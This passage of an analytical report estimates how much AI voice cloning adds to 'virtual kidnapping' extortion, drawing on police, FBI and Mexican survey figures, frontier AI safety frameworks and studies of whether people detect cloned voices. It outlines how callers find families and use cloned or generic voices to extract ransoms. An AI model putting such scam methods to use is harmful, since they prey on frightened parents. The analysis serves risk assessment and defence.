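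We can use the same figures to roughly estimate how many of the calls known to police ended in a payment. If the average payment was between $1,000 and $2,000, then $114,000 represents 57 to 114 payments, or 23% to 46% of the 250 calls. If everyone had paid as much as Valerie Sobel, who wired $4,000, there would have been 28 or 29 payments, or about 11%. So probably between 10% and 50% of the known calls ended in a payment, but we can infer very little from this about the calls police didn't know about.

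Across all of Operation Hotel Tango, Jakobs reported more than 80 identified victims in California, Minnesota, Idaho and Texas, and losses of more than $87,000. This comes to about $1,090 a victim. The average for those who paid was probably higher, because officials in this case also counted people who had only received a demand as victims.

The FBI's total for four states is smaller than the police total for Los Angeles alone, although the FBI published its total a few months later. The FBI probably counted only the losses it could connect to its own investigation, while the police counted every such call they knew of in the city. The two totals must overlap, so adding them would count some victims twice.

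A few large payments can change these averages a lot. If the FBI's total for Hotel Tango includes all of the $25,000 that the Texas victim had in cash, that victim accounts for more than a quarter of the losses, and the others lost about $785 each on average.

Callers in the Acosta case sometimes demanded far more than these averages. Courthouse News' *Woman Arrested in 3-State 'Virtual Kidnapping' Scheme* describes one who demanded $15,000 from someone in The Woodlands, north of Houston, with $2,000 to be wired and the rest taken to a drop-off point. A mother whom prosecutors called Victim No. 79 testified that the caller wanted $10,000. Judging by that victim number, prosecutors seem to have had a longer list than the 39 people in the indictment, perhaps the FBI's list of more than 80.

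Courthouse News reported that those 39 people received their calls between August 20 and October 21, 2015. If they lost as much on average as the people in the Los Angeles count, the caller took in about $8,900 a month, or about $21,000 at the Hotel Tango average. Either way, Arbuthnot's $10,000 is believable for a busy period.

Virtual kidnapping is less believable as a steady income. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Julio Manuel Reyes Zuniga and the people working for him tricked at least 30 victims into paying, and families in such schemes send thousands of dollars on average. The calls went on for nearly three years, so investigators found fewer than one paying victim a month. At $2,000 to $5,000 each, 30 victims would have paid $60,000 to $150,000, or about $1,800 to $4,400 a month.

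To make $10,000 a month from payments of $1,000 to $2,000, Reyes Zuniga would have needed 170 to 340 of them over that period. The FBI would then have found between one in 11 and one in six of the people who paid. That is possible, since few victims of phone extortion go to the authorities, but it's just as possible that Reyes Zuniga earned less.

The outcome of his case doesn't settle the question. He pleaded guilty to one count each of conspiracy to commit extortion and conspiracy to launder money, and was sentenced to the 40 months he had already served, according to Audacy's *San Pedro man sentenced to time served in 'virtual kidnapping' extortion scam*. Acosta, who collected money for another caller, got more than twice as long. A hearing on restitution, or repayment to victims, was still to come.

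### What share of Mexican victims paid

Mexico's survey covers extortion attempts that respondents remember. INEGI publishes the share of extortions in which the victim handed over what the criminal demanded.

The table combines that share with the share of extortions not made by phone, which is 100% minus the phone share INEGI reports. The figures come from INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE) 2024* (2024), and those up to 2022 match its *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE) 2023* (2023).

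| Year | Extortions in which the victim paid | Extortions not made by phone |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 2013 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 2014 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 2015 | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 2016 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 2017 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2018 | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| 2019 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 2020 | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| 2021 | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| 2022 | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 12.9% | 14.4% |

The first column gives the payment rate for all extortion in Mexico. Most of it happens by phone, but the column also covers protection rackets, and a shopkeeper can't hang up on someone who demands money in person. The rate for phone calls could therefore be much lower than the column shows, but it can't be much higher. Even if every payment in 2022 had followed a phone call, only 9.7% of phone extortions would have ended in a payment.

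The two columns rise and fall together closely (their correlation is 0.96), which suggests that most of the payments came from extortion in person. If the payment rate for each kind of extortion had stayed constant, a straight line fitted to the 12 years would put the rate at about 1% for phone calls and just under 80% for everything else. These estimates are rough, because both rates may well have changed, and the line fits almost as well with a phone rate anywhere from zero to a little over 2%.

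The share of extortions that victims paid rose from 8.7% to 12.9% in 2023, the year when voice-cloning services began to spread. INEGI considers the change statistically significant, but the rise alone doesn't establish that cloned voices made the calls more convincing.

The total number of extortions rose from 4.7 million to 4.9 million, and the number paid rose by about 220,000, from roughly 410,000 to 630,000. Extortions not made by phone rose by about 240,000, from 470,000 to 710,000, while those made by phone stayed at about 4.2 million. If most people threatened in person pay, that growth is enough to explain nearly all of the extra payments. Cloned voices might still have had a small effect, but these figures are not evidence of one.

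### What helplines add

From January to mid-June 2020, before voice cloning was common, staff at the Mexico City helpline recorded 8,885 extortion attempts in which the victim paid nothing and 414 in which the victim paid at least once, according to Consejo Ciudadano. The payment rate among people who contacted the helpline was therefore 4.5%.

Even this figure depends on what counts as an extortion. In 39% of the extortion reports, the caller was only probing for information about possible victims, for example by pretending to be from a bank or an insurer. If nobody paid after a probing call, the payment rate for the remaining reports was about 7%. The council has said that 88% of the extortions reported to it were only attempts, which would put the payment rate nearer 12%. It doesn't give a separate payment rate for virtual kidnapping.

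People who reported fraud to the same helpline had paid much more often, in 670 of 2,941 cases (23%). Differences in when people report may explain this, so it doesn't necessarily mean that fraud works better than threats. The largest group of fraud reports, 35%, concerned buying and selling online, where people often discover the fraud only after sending the money. A threatening call is alarming from the start, so people have a reason to report it whether or not they pay. Family emergency scams, in which the caller claims that a relative has been injured, arrested or in an accident, made up only 9% of the fraud reports.

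In the neighboring State of Mexico, the security ministry announced that its advice had prevented the payment of 84.01% of the money criminals demanded in extortion and phone fraud between December 1 and 25, 2025, or 27.5 million pesos (Secretaría de Seguridad del Estado de México, 2025). Criminals had therefore demanded about 32.7 million pesos and received about 5.2 million. Because the percentage measures money, it doesn't show what share of victims paid.

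Diario Puntual reported a similar result for another period, with 748 reports and 93.3% of the money kept from the criminals. *Estado de México registra más de 3 mil reportes por extorsión* (Torres, June 2026) put the savings at more than 30.6 million pesos from 3,457 reports in under a month.

The share of ransom money saved can be very different from the share of victims who avoid paying, because criminals often demand far more than they expect to get. The Los Angeles police sergeant bargained his caller down from $1 million to $350. If he had paid the $350, 99.97% of the ransom would have counted as saved, even though the scam had worked.

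The people in these figures are also a selected group, because they all phoned for help. Many probably phoned before they had sent anything, which makes payment look less common than it is among victims in general. But people who hung up at once had little reason to phone, and those who had already paid had a strong one, which makes payment look more common. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

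In every year from 2012 to 2023, at least 87% of extortion victims in Mexico handed over nothing, and most of them never contacted the authorities, so the ministry can't take credit for all of the money that victims kept. To show that its advice works, the ministry would need to compare the people it advised with similar people it didn't advise.

Virtual kidnapping may be only a small part of the State of Mexico's total. The ministry's 2,523 reports for December included 1,076 of phone extortion and 749 of phone fraud. In 899 reports, the caller claimed to have investigated the victim and threatened to harm them. In 235, the caller pretended to be a relative or acquaintance. The category that sounds closest to virtual kidnapping, extortion in which someone pretends to be a victim, had 88 reports.

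For phone extortion in Mexico before voice cloning, a reasonable guess is that 1% to 5% of the people who remembered a call had paid. The lower end comes from the survey and the upper end from the Mexico City helpline's 4.5%. At that rate, 500,000 to 1.5 million virtual kidnapping calls a year would have led to 5,000 to 75,000 payments. The real rate for virtual kidnapping could be higher, because a threat to a child is more frightening than most threats, or lower, because a parent can disprove it with one phone call.

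### Harm to people who paid nothing

Counting only payments leaves out people who believed the call but did not pay. Kathie Gross, whose daughter was safe all along, told AARP that the call gave her the worst fear and panic she had ever felt. The Los Angeles sergeant had spent his career around violent crime, but he told the Los Angeles Times that his training was little help once the threat was to his own daughter.

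Arbuthnot thought that people who believed for even an hour that their child had been kidnapped were traumatized, whether or not they lost money. The couple who searched dumpsters for their son's body had paid, and after he came home safe they still feared a cartel would come after them for more. Arbuthnot said they had been different people since the call.

The most detailed evidence of lasting harm comes from Acosta's sentencing, about three years after the calls. Victim No. 79 testified that she still had terrible panic attacks and was taking an antidepressant for them. Another mother said her legs gave way during the call and she fell to the floor. When she told the caller she was getting sick, he threatened to shoot her daughter if she didn't listen. Prosecutors tend to choose witnesses who were badly affected, so their accounts show how severe the harm can be, but not how common it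 is.

In INEGI's survey, 24.7% of crime victims in Mexico in 2023 reported emotional or psychological harm as the main effect, compared with 54.0% who reported financial harm. The emotional share may well be higher for virtual kidnapping than for crime in general, since callers rely mainly on fear and most people who get the call lose no money. But people who realize within seconds that it's a scam may suffer hardly any harm.

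The number of people harmed therefore depends mostly on how many believed the caller, and nobody has counted them. In the illustrative month, 50 people believe the caller and seven pay, so a count of payments would miss the other 43.

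## What marginal uplift means and what to compare it with

Marginal uplift is the harm that occurs with an AI tool minus the harm that would have occurred without it:

marginal uplift = harm with the tool − harm without the tool

Both terms must cover the same place, period and kinds of harm. For virtual kidnapping in Mexico in 2024, the first term is the harm callers did that year, and the second is the harm they would have done if nobody could clone a voice. Nobody can observe the second term, so researchers can only estimate it, for instance from earlier years or from places where criminals lacked voice-cloning tools.

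An earlier year can differ from the current one in more than the absence of the tool. Reports of virtual kidnapping to the Mexico City helpline more than halved between 2019 and 2020, probably because families were at home together. Anyone who measured the effect of new software by comparing those two years would have wrongly concluded that it prevented thousands of crimes.

### Gross harm, capability and number of users

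Gross AI-linked harm is all the harm in cases where AI was used or mentioned, and it can be much larger than marginal uplift. The prisoner in the illustrative month gets $10,500 from seven families by making cold calls. If he instead spent the month researching 200 families and cloning a child's voice for each one, and got $1,500 from each of ten families, the gross AI-linked harm would be $15,000, but the marginal uplift would be only the extra $4,500.

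A reporter who tracked down the ten families could truthfully write that none of them would have lost anything without the voice clone, because the scammer would never have called them. But seven other families, who will never know it, kept their money because the scammer was too busy to phone them.

The attributable fraction, which is the share of the harm in AI-assisted cases that would not have happened without AI, doesn't solve this problem. In this example it is 100%, so multiplying it by the gross harm gives $15,000, more than three times the uplift. The fraction covers only the calls in which criminals used AI, so this method gives the right answer only if the tool doesn't change what happens in other calls.

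A tool's capability is also different from its marginal uplift. Software that copied a daughter's voice perfectly would add nothing to a call in which four words sobbed by a stranger were enough to convince the parent. Yet according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly base their safety rules on capability, taking extra precautions when a model's performance reaches a set threshold, whereas established risk management starts from how likely and how severe a harm is. Relying on capability is understandable, because developers can test it before a release but can't count victims until afterward.

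The number of criminals using a tool is also a poor measure of uplift. If every caller in a Mexican prison switched to cloned voices and earned the same as before, usage would be 100% but the financial uplift would be zero. But one caller who used a clone to extort $200,000 from a rich family would barely change the number of users.

### Four invented calls

In each of these calls, the caller uses a cloned voice, and any family that pays sends $1,500.

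A mother might hear an AI clone of her son's voice begging for help and pay. If she would also have paid after hearing a stranger scream, as parents did in Operation Hotel Tango, the clone added nothing to her loss. If it had kept her frightened for longer or led her to pay a second time, only the extra fear and the second payment would count as uplift.

If a father pays a $1,500 ransom because he recognizes his daughter's cloned voice, and he would have hung up on a generic scream, the whole $1,500 is uplift. The hour he spends believing that a gang has her is also uplift, and it would count even if he refused to pay.

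A criminal who used to pose as a bank employee switches to virtual kidnapping because voice cloning has made it easier. He gets $1,500 from a family in the time it used to take him to get $1,000 from a bank customer. The uplift is $1,500 for virtual kidnapping and $500 for phone crime as a whole. A police kidnapping squad might want the first figure, while a government deciding whether to regulate cloning software needs the second. The dollar figures also understate the change, because losing $1,000 to a fake bank employee is much less frightening than being told that your child is about to lose a finger.

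Uplift can also be negative. Suppose a caller plays a clone of a daughter's voice, but it sounds flat and says "Mom" when the daughter has always said "Mama", and the mother hangs up. A scream without AI would have convinced her to pay $1,500, so using the clone lost the caller that amount.

| Invented call | Loss with the clone | Loss without it | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother who would have paid anyway | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 |
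| Father who would have hung up | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Criminal who gave up bank fraud | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Bad clone that exposed the fraud | $0 | $1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Total | $4,500 | $4,000 | $500 |

The gross AI-linked loss is nine times the uplift. If only virtual kidnapping counts, the $1,000 from bank fraud is excluded and the total uplift is $1,500. The call with the bad clone is also the most likely to be missing from real data, since few people report a failed call.

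Marginal uplift measures how much harm a tool added. Who should answer for the harm is a separate question, and someone may be to blame even when the uplift is zero. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

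### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

The best-known method for assessing uplift from AI comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. They call the added danger "marginal risk", meaning the extent to which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. Their six steps work just as well for voice cloning:

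1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A prisoner who makes cold calls and a caller who has studied one family are different threats, because the prisoner doesn't know whose voice to clone.
2. Describe the existing risk without the tool. For Mexico, this would be the rough estimate of 5,000 to 75,000 payments a year before voice cloning.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Spam filters can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. In the same way, reaching the supposed hostage ends an ordinary virtual kidnapping however good the voice was.
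4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defenses. A language model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little to what a malicious reader could already find.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new. Families might agree on a code word, for example, or phone companies might learn to flag synthetic speech.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly the tool will get cheaper and how fast criminals will adapt.

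Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. For voice-cloning scams, they chose a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone. It clearly identified the threat as financial scams by people with or without expertise in machine learning, and it stated its assumptions. It mentioned financial crime as an existing risk but contained little about how much damage voice scams were doing. It described the safeguards at two companies, Lyrebird and Synthesia, with little analysis of whether they worked. It discussed the dangers of publishing cloning research openly, but hardly compared them with those of closed models or other technologies that criminals could use for the same scams. It also covered ways to reduce the danger, such as delaying releases, without establishing how much they would help.

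An incomplete analysis can't establish by itself that a tool has made things worse, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that it isn't necessarily flawed. Some of the missing comparison was available in 2019, because Operation Hotel Tango had already documented many families who were deceived without a cloned voice. A baseline can sometimes be measured directly. Kapoor and colleagues credit a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material with doing this, since it found that less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated.

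They also assessed two kinds of misuse. They judged that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but that took skill, while an open model adapted to one person's face let almost anybody produce them.

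The conclusion about fake sexual images doesn't carry over to virtual kidnapping, even though voice cloning also copies a particular person and requires little skill. A fake sexual image does harm as soon as other people see it, but a cloned voice does harm only if a parent believes it, and some parents believed a stranger's voice even without cloning.

The framework has limits that its creators acknowledge. It doesn't weigh a tool's benefits against its risks, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release the tool. It also doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

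### Choosing a baseline

Measured uplift depends heavily on what "without the tool" means. In a hypothetical country, virtual kidnappers would receive 1,000 payments a year without generative AI, 1,020 with the tools of 2022, and 1,200 with all the tools already public in 2026. A company then releases a new voice-cloning model, and the number rises to 1,210. The uplift is 210 payments compared with no generative AI, 190 compared with the 2022 tools, and 10 compared with the tools already public. All three figures are correct, but only the last is the effect of the new model alone.

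A world without generative AI is the right baseline for measuring how much AI has added to virtual kidnapping. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar baseline, the risk without large language models, and estimates it from historical frequencies, case studies and expert opinion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to crimes such as phishing and ransomware, and defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. This marginal risk is closer to the uplift AI could cause than to the uplift it has caused so far, because many criminals stick with methods that already work.

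Virtual kidnapping has a long record from before voice cloning, so this baseline is easier to estimate than it is for most crimes. But it has to be adjusted for later changes that are unrelated to cloned voices. Parents in 2026 can often see their children's location on a phone, which makes the scam harder, and can send money by app within seconds, which makes it easier.

A fixed year, such as 2022, is simpler to state, and it stays the same as new tools come out. A 2022 baseline still includes some AI, since Lyrebird and Synthesia were already working on synthetic media in 2019. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling its most dangerous models, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as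 an example baseline for novel biological or chemical weapons.

The two years would give very different results for voice cloning. Cloning services that anyone could use began to spread in about 2023, so a baseline set at the end of that year would already include much of what a virtual kidnapper needs. The uplift since then could be small even if the total effect of cloning were large.

Neither company applies its baseline to phone extortion, which causes far less harm than these policies are meant to address. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The highest estimate for Mexico before voice cloning was 75,000 payments a year, which even at $2,000 each would total $150 million.

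Publicly available tools are a natural baseline for a developer deciding whether to release another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get, but that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. It also warns that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm will follow. For example, someone could later build a freely available voice-cloning model into an app that needs only a link to a child's videos to clone the child's voice.

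A human impersonator is a different kind of baseline because it is usually used to compare performance on a task rather than amounts of harm. For a few screamed words, the prisoners' recordings were good enough, and software was unlikely to produce them much more cheaply. But hardly anyone could imitate a particular stranger's daughter through several minutes of conversation. This comparison is therefore useful mainly for separating the resemblance to one person, which is new with cloning, from the sound of someone in distress.

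With any of these baselines, a percentage increase can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. If a million people in Mexico get a virtual kidnapping call in a year, a 5% rise means 50,000 more calls. The scheme in which callers send a traveler from hotel to hotel is rarer, so it could double and still add far fewer victims.

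### OpenAI's restrictions on voices in 2024

Other companies' voice-cloning tools were already available in August 2024, when OpenAI decided how its own model, GPT-4o, should handle voices. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, replying in about a third of a second on average, and generate new voices from a short clip. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI warned that voice generation could increase fraud by impersonation.

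OpenAI therefore limited the model to preset voices made with voice actors, and used those voices as the correct answers in training. It also added a separate classifier that compared the speech with the chosen voice as the model produced it, and blocked the output if they didn't match. These safeguards were useful even without attempted fraud, because in rare cases during testing the model had imitated the user's voice by accident. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice, and about 4% of the English outputs it flagged were false alarms.

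OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk of unauthorized voices in its own product was minimal. That conclusion is little help in estimating how many frauds the restriction prevented. It may have prevented very few, because a virtual kidnapper who wanted a cloned voice could get one with other tools that were already public.

It probably prevented some calls, though. ChatGPT was far better known than most cloning services, and some callers would have tried it only because it was already on their phones. GPT-4o could also have answered a parent's questions in the child's voice with almost no delay, which software that only reads out typed text can't do. Checking only whether cloning was available somewhere would miss both effects.

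### When small increments accumulate

The usual objection to comparing each new tool with existing ones is that every release can look harmless while the total harm keeps growing. Suppose ten cloning tools come out one after another and each raises the number of payments by 3%. A regulator who blocks only tools that add 5% or more will approve all ten, and 1,000 payments a year will become 1,344.

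The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk and judge each increment against it. If the limit were 20% above a fixed baseline year, the regulator in this example would approve six tools and stop the seventh. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that AI developers were inconsistent about whether their baselines included existing AI. It recommended that they specify this and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

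*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about open models. It accepts that comparing models can be valuable, but calls it a "slippery slope" to base a decision to release an open model on comparisons with earlier open releases. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can't withdraw them if the model turns out to be dangerous, as it could with a closed model.

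The most hostile version of the objection is in a forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, which is about AI systems that might kill everyone, not fraud. It points out that a company can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total goes up by 10%, though each can call its own share minor. The post also rejects the excuse that others are behaving just as badly, since a laboratory that risks starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because another is equally careless.

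But small increments don't always add up to much. In a reply to the post, a reader imagines developers who are each 80% likely to build a superintelligent AI, with a 90% chance that the first one built will be deadly. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and a third raises it by only 2.9 percentage points, because the first developer had already created most of the danger. Similarly, once virtual kidnappers have one cheap, convincing voice-cloning tool, a tenth tool may make hardly any difference.

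If researchers compare each tool with the ones before it and measure the increments correctly, the increments add up exactly to the difference between the latest year and the first. But people rarely add them up, and small increments often can't be measured. Even a 20% rise in virtual kidnapping would be lost among the ordinary changes in Mexico's figures, so nobody could detect ten separate rises of 3%. A fixed baseline gives researchers one large difference to look for.

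The *International AI Safety Report* adds that better defenses can keep the uplift low even as the tools improve. This is plausible for virtual kidnapping because the main defense, checking on the relative, works equally well against newer tools.

### How developers treat risk that rivals have created

Williams and colleagues found that 13 organizations had published AI safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

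OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so these conditions may change.

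Meta's test is stricter about causation. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would qualify, because criminals could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

When a developer relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's, the risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold, and all three are questionable for virtual kidnapping. A prisoner with a smuggled phone may know only the most famous apps, and he might use one model to research a family and another to clone the child's voice.

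*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that if companies include the risks they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because the company allowed comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

Anthropic moved toward such comparisons in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, although a clause added in 2024 let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky defended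 the change in *responsible scaling policy v3*, published the same day as the new policy, writing that the policy had always included warnings that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from its commitments to pause.

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 partly addresses the objection about accumulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

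## Which parts of the call generative AI changes

A virtual kidnapper has to find somebody to call, frighten them with a voice, keep them on the phone and get their money before they reach the relative who is supposedly being held. Generative AI could help at every stage, but much more at some than at others. A big improvement at one stage adds little to the caller's income if that income depends mainly on another stage.

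### Finding a family

The prisoners in Operation Hotel Tango mostly skipped this stage by making cold calls. A caller who wants to use a cloned voice can't do that, because he has to know before he dials whose parent will answer and where to find a recording of the child. That research takes time.

AI could save some of that time, because a language model can read a family's public posts and work out who is related to whom much faster than a person can. But some callers were doing this by hand years before voice cloning.

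It is hard to say how much time AI saves criminals in researching a victim, because experiments with AI callers tend to start after that research is finished. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system called ViKing that phones people and tries to talk them into revealing secrets. It needs a phone number and a profile of the person before it can call, and in the experiment the participants supplied their own names and numbers.

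Software also can't find information that isn't online. Many parents' cell numbers aren't public, and a ten-year-old may never have posted a video. The caller still needs the child to be out of reach when he phones, which is largely a matter of luck even if he has studied the family.

Families of missing people are an exception. In its December 2025 warning, the FBI told anyone posting about a missing person to expect scammers to contact them with false information. A caller can exploit these families without AI because they have already published a name and usually a photo, they want strangers to call, and they can't disprove the caller's story by phoning the relative.

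### The voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, published in Scientific Reports, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) directly tested whether a clone can pass for a particular person. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each. They then played 304 listeners pairs of clips, with different words in each clip, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't tell the listeners that some of the voices were artificial.

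| Pair of clips | How often the median listener heard one person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of the same speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The last row is roughly the best a caller could expect without cloning, using an accomplice who happened to sound like the daughter. The gap between 11% and 83% is therefore a fair measure of how much cloning adds to the resemblance, at least among listeners who are calm and don't know the speaker.

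Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Barrington and her colleagues point out that these listeners were giving the voices their full attention, so people on a real call may be easier to fool. But a parent, unlike the listeners, has heard the child's voice for years. The clips also averaged only about five seconds and were clearer than an ordinary phone call. A poor line would probably hide some of a clone's flaws, but also some of the detail that makes a voice recognizable.

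Listeners were better at telling real voices from artificial ones when the clips were longer or the speech was unscripted. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. In a virtual kidnapping the parent rarely gets the chance, because the supposed child sobs a few words and then a man takes over the phone. Hearing so little makes the parent less likely to detect a clone, but the same was true of the generic recordings that prisoners played in 2015.

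More recent results are similar. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game of spotting fake voices. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, hardly fewer than the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game. The average hides a difference between systems, though. For voices from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a criminal to get, the figure was only 61.3%. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells such voices.)

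The larger change was in how players judged real recordings. They accepted 72.7% as real in 2021 but only 64.1% in 2026. Growing suspicion should make cloned voices less useful to a kidnapper, but it could also weaken the best defense against him, which is speaking to the supposed victim. When Audrey Tognotti's husband put their daughter on the phone in 2016 to prove that she was safe, Audrey still wasn't convinced. Knowing about voice cloning gives a parent one more reason to doubt such a call.

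AI-generated voices could also be compared with a human mimic's. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes an experiment in which people had more trouble spotting fake political speeches voiced by software than ones voiced by an actor. The 2026 survey concludes that people can't reliably detect AI voices by listening alone.

### Voices that the listener knows

Studies have had conflicting results on whether knowing the speaker helps people detect a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies. In one, people who knew a university professor recognized a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time.

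López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned celebrity interviews to 28 Spanish speakers. The listeners judged 76.7% of the clips correctly when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. But the paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

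People don't know a professor or a celebrity's voice as well as a parent knows a daughter's. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, came closer to that familiarity by recording pairs of people who knew each other and cloning their voices. The 47 participants who rated their friends' voices found the clones less trustworthy than the real recordings, or about equally trustworthy. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. This suggests that people who know a speaker well can hear something off in a clone that sounds fine to strangers. However, rating a voice as less trustworthy isn't the same as recognizing it as fake, and these participants weren't afraid for anyone's life.

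Fear is the hardest condition to reproduce, and experiments have put listeners under far less strain than hearing that a gang has their child. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to judge clones of newsreaders while doing a simple memory task. The task didn't generally make their judgments less accurate. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tried to influence the emotions of 47 listeners before they marked the parts of recordings that sounded artificial. This priming had no overall effect on accuracy, but the listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech.

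*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human voices from AI voices reading the openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, sometimes calmly and sometimes urgently. The listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. But the voices were generic male ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI voice could pass for a relative's.

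*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the real crime, which was also one of the smallest. Researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other got a scam call in that voice, apparently from that person's number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive. A success rate from seven pairs would mean little, however, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the familiar voice from that of the familiar number. Caller ID can be convincing even without a clone, as it was for the older of the two Los Angeles sisters in 2019.

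### From a convincing voice to a ransom

A listening test measures only whether people mistake a cloned voice for a real one. A parent who pays has also believed the kidnapping story, failed to reach the child, found the money and sent it. Suppose 83 of every 100 parents accepted a cloned voice as their child's, the same share as in Barrington's study, and all 83 believed the story. If 14% of them paid, as in the illustrative month, about 12 of the 100 would send money. The true figure would probably be lower, since some parents who accepted the voice would know their child was at home.

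Many people also have the habit of checking with relatives. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. Many said they already contacted relatives directly when something seemed suspicious and would do the same with a cloned voice. One planned to ask the caller who else in the family knew, then phone that person. Checking only works if the call seems suspicious, and people may not follow their plans when a virtual kidnapper threatens to hurt their child if they hang up.

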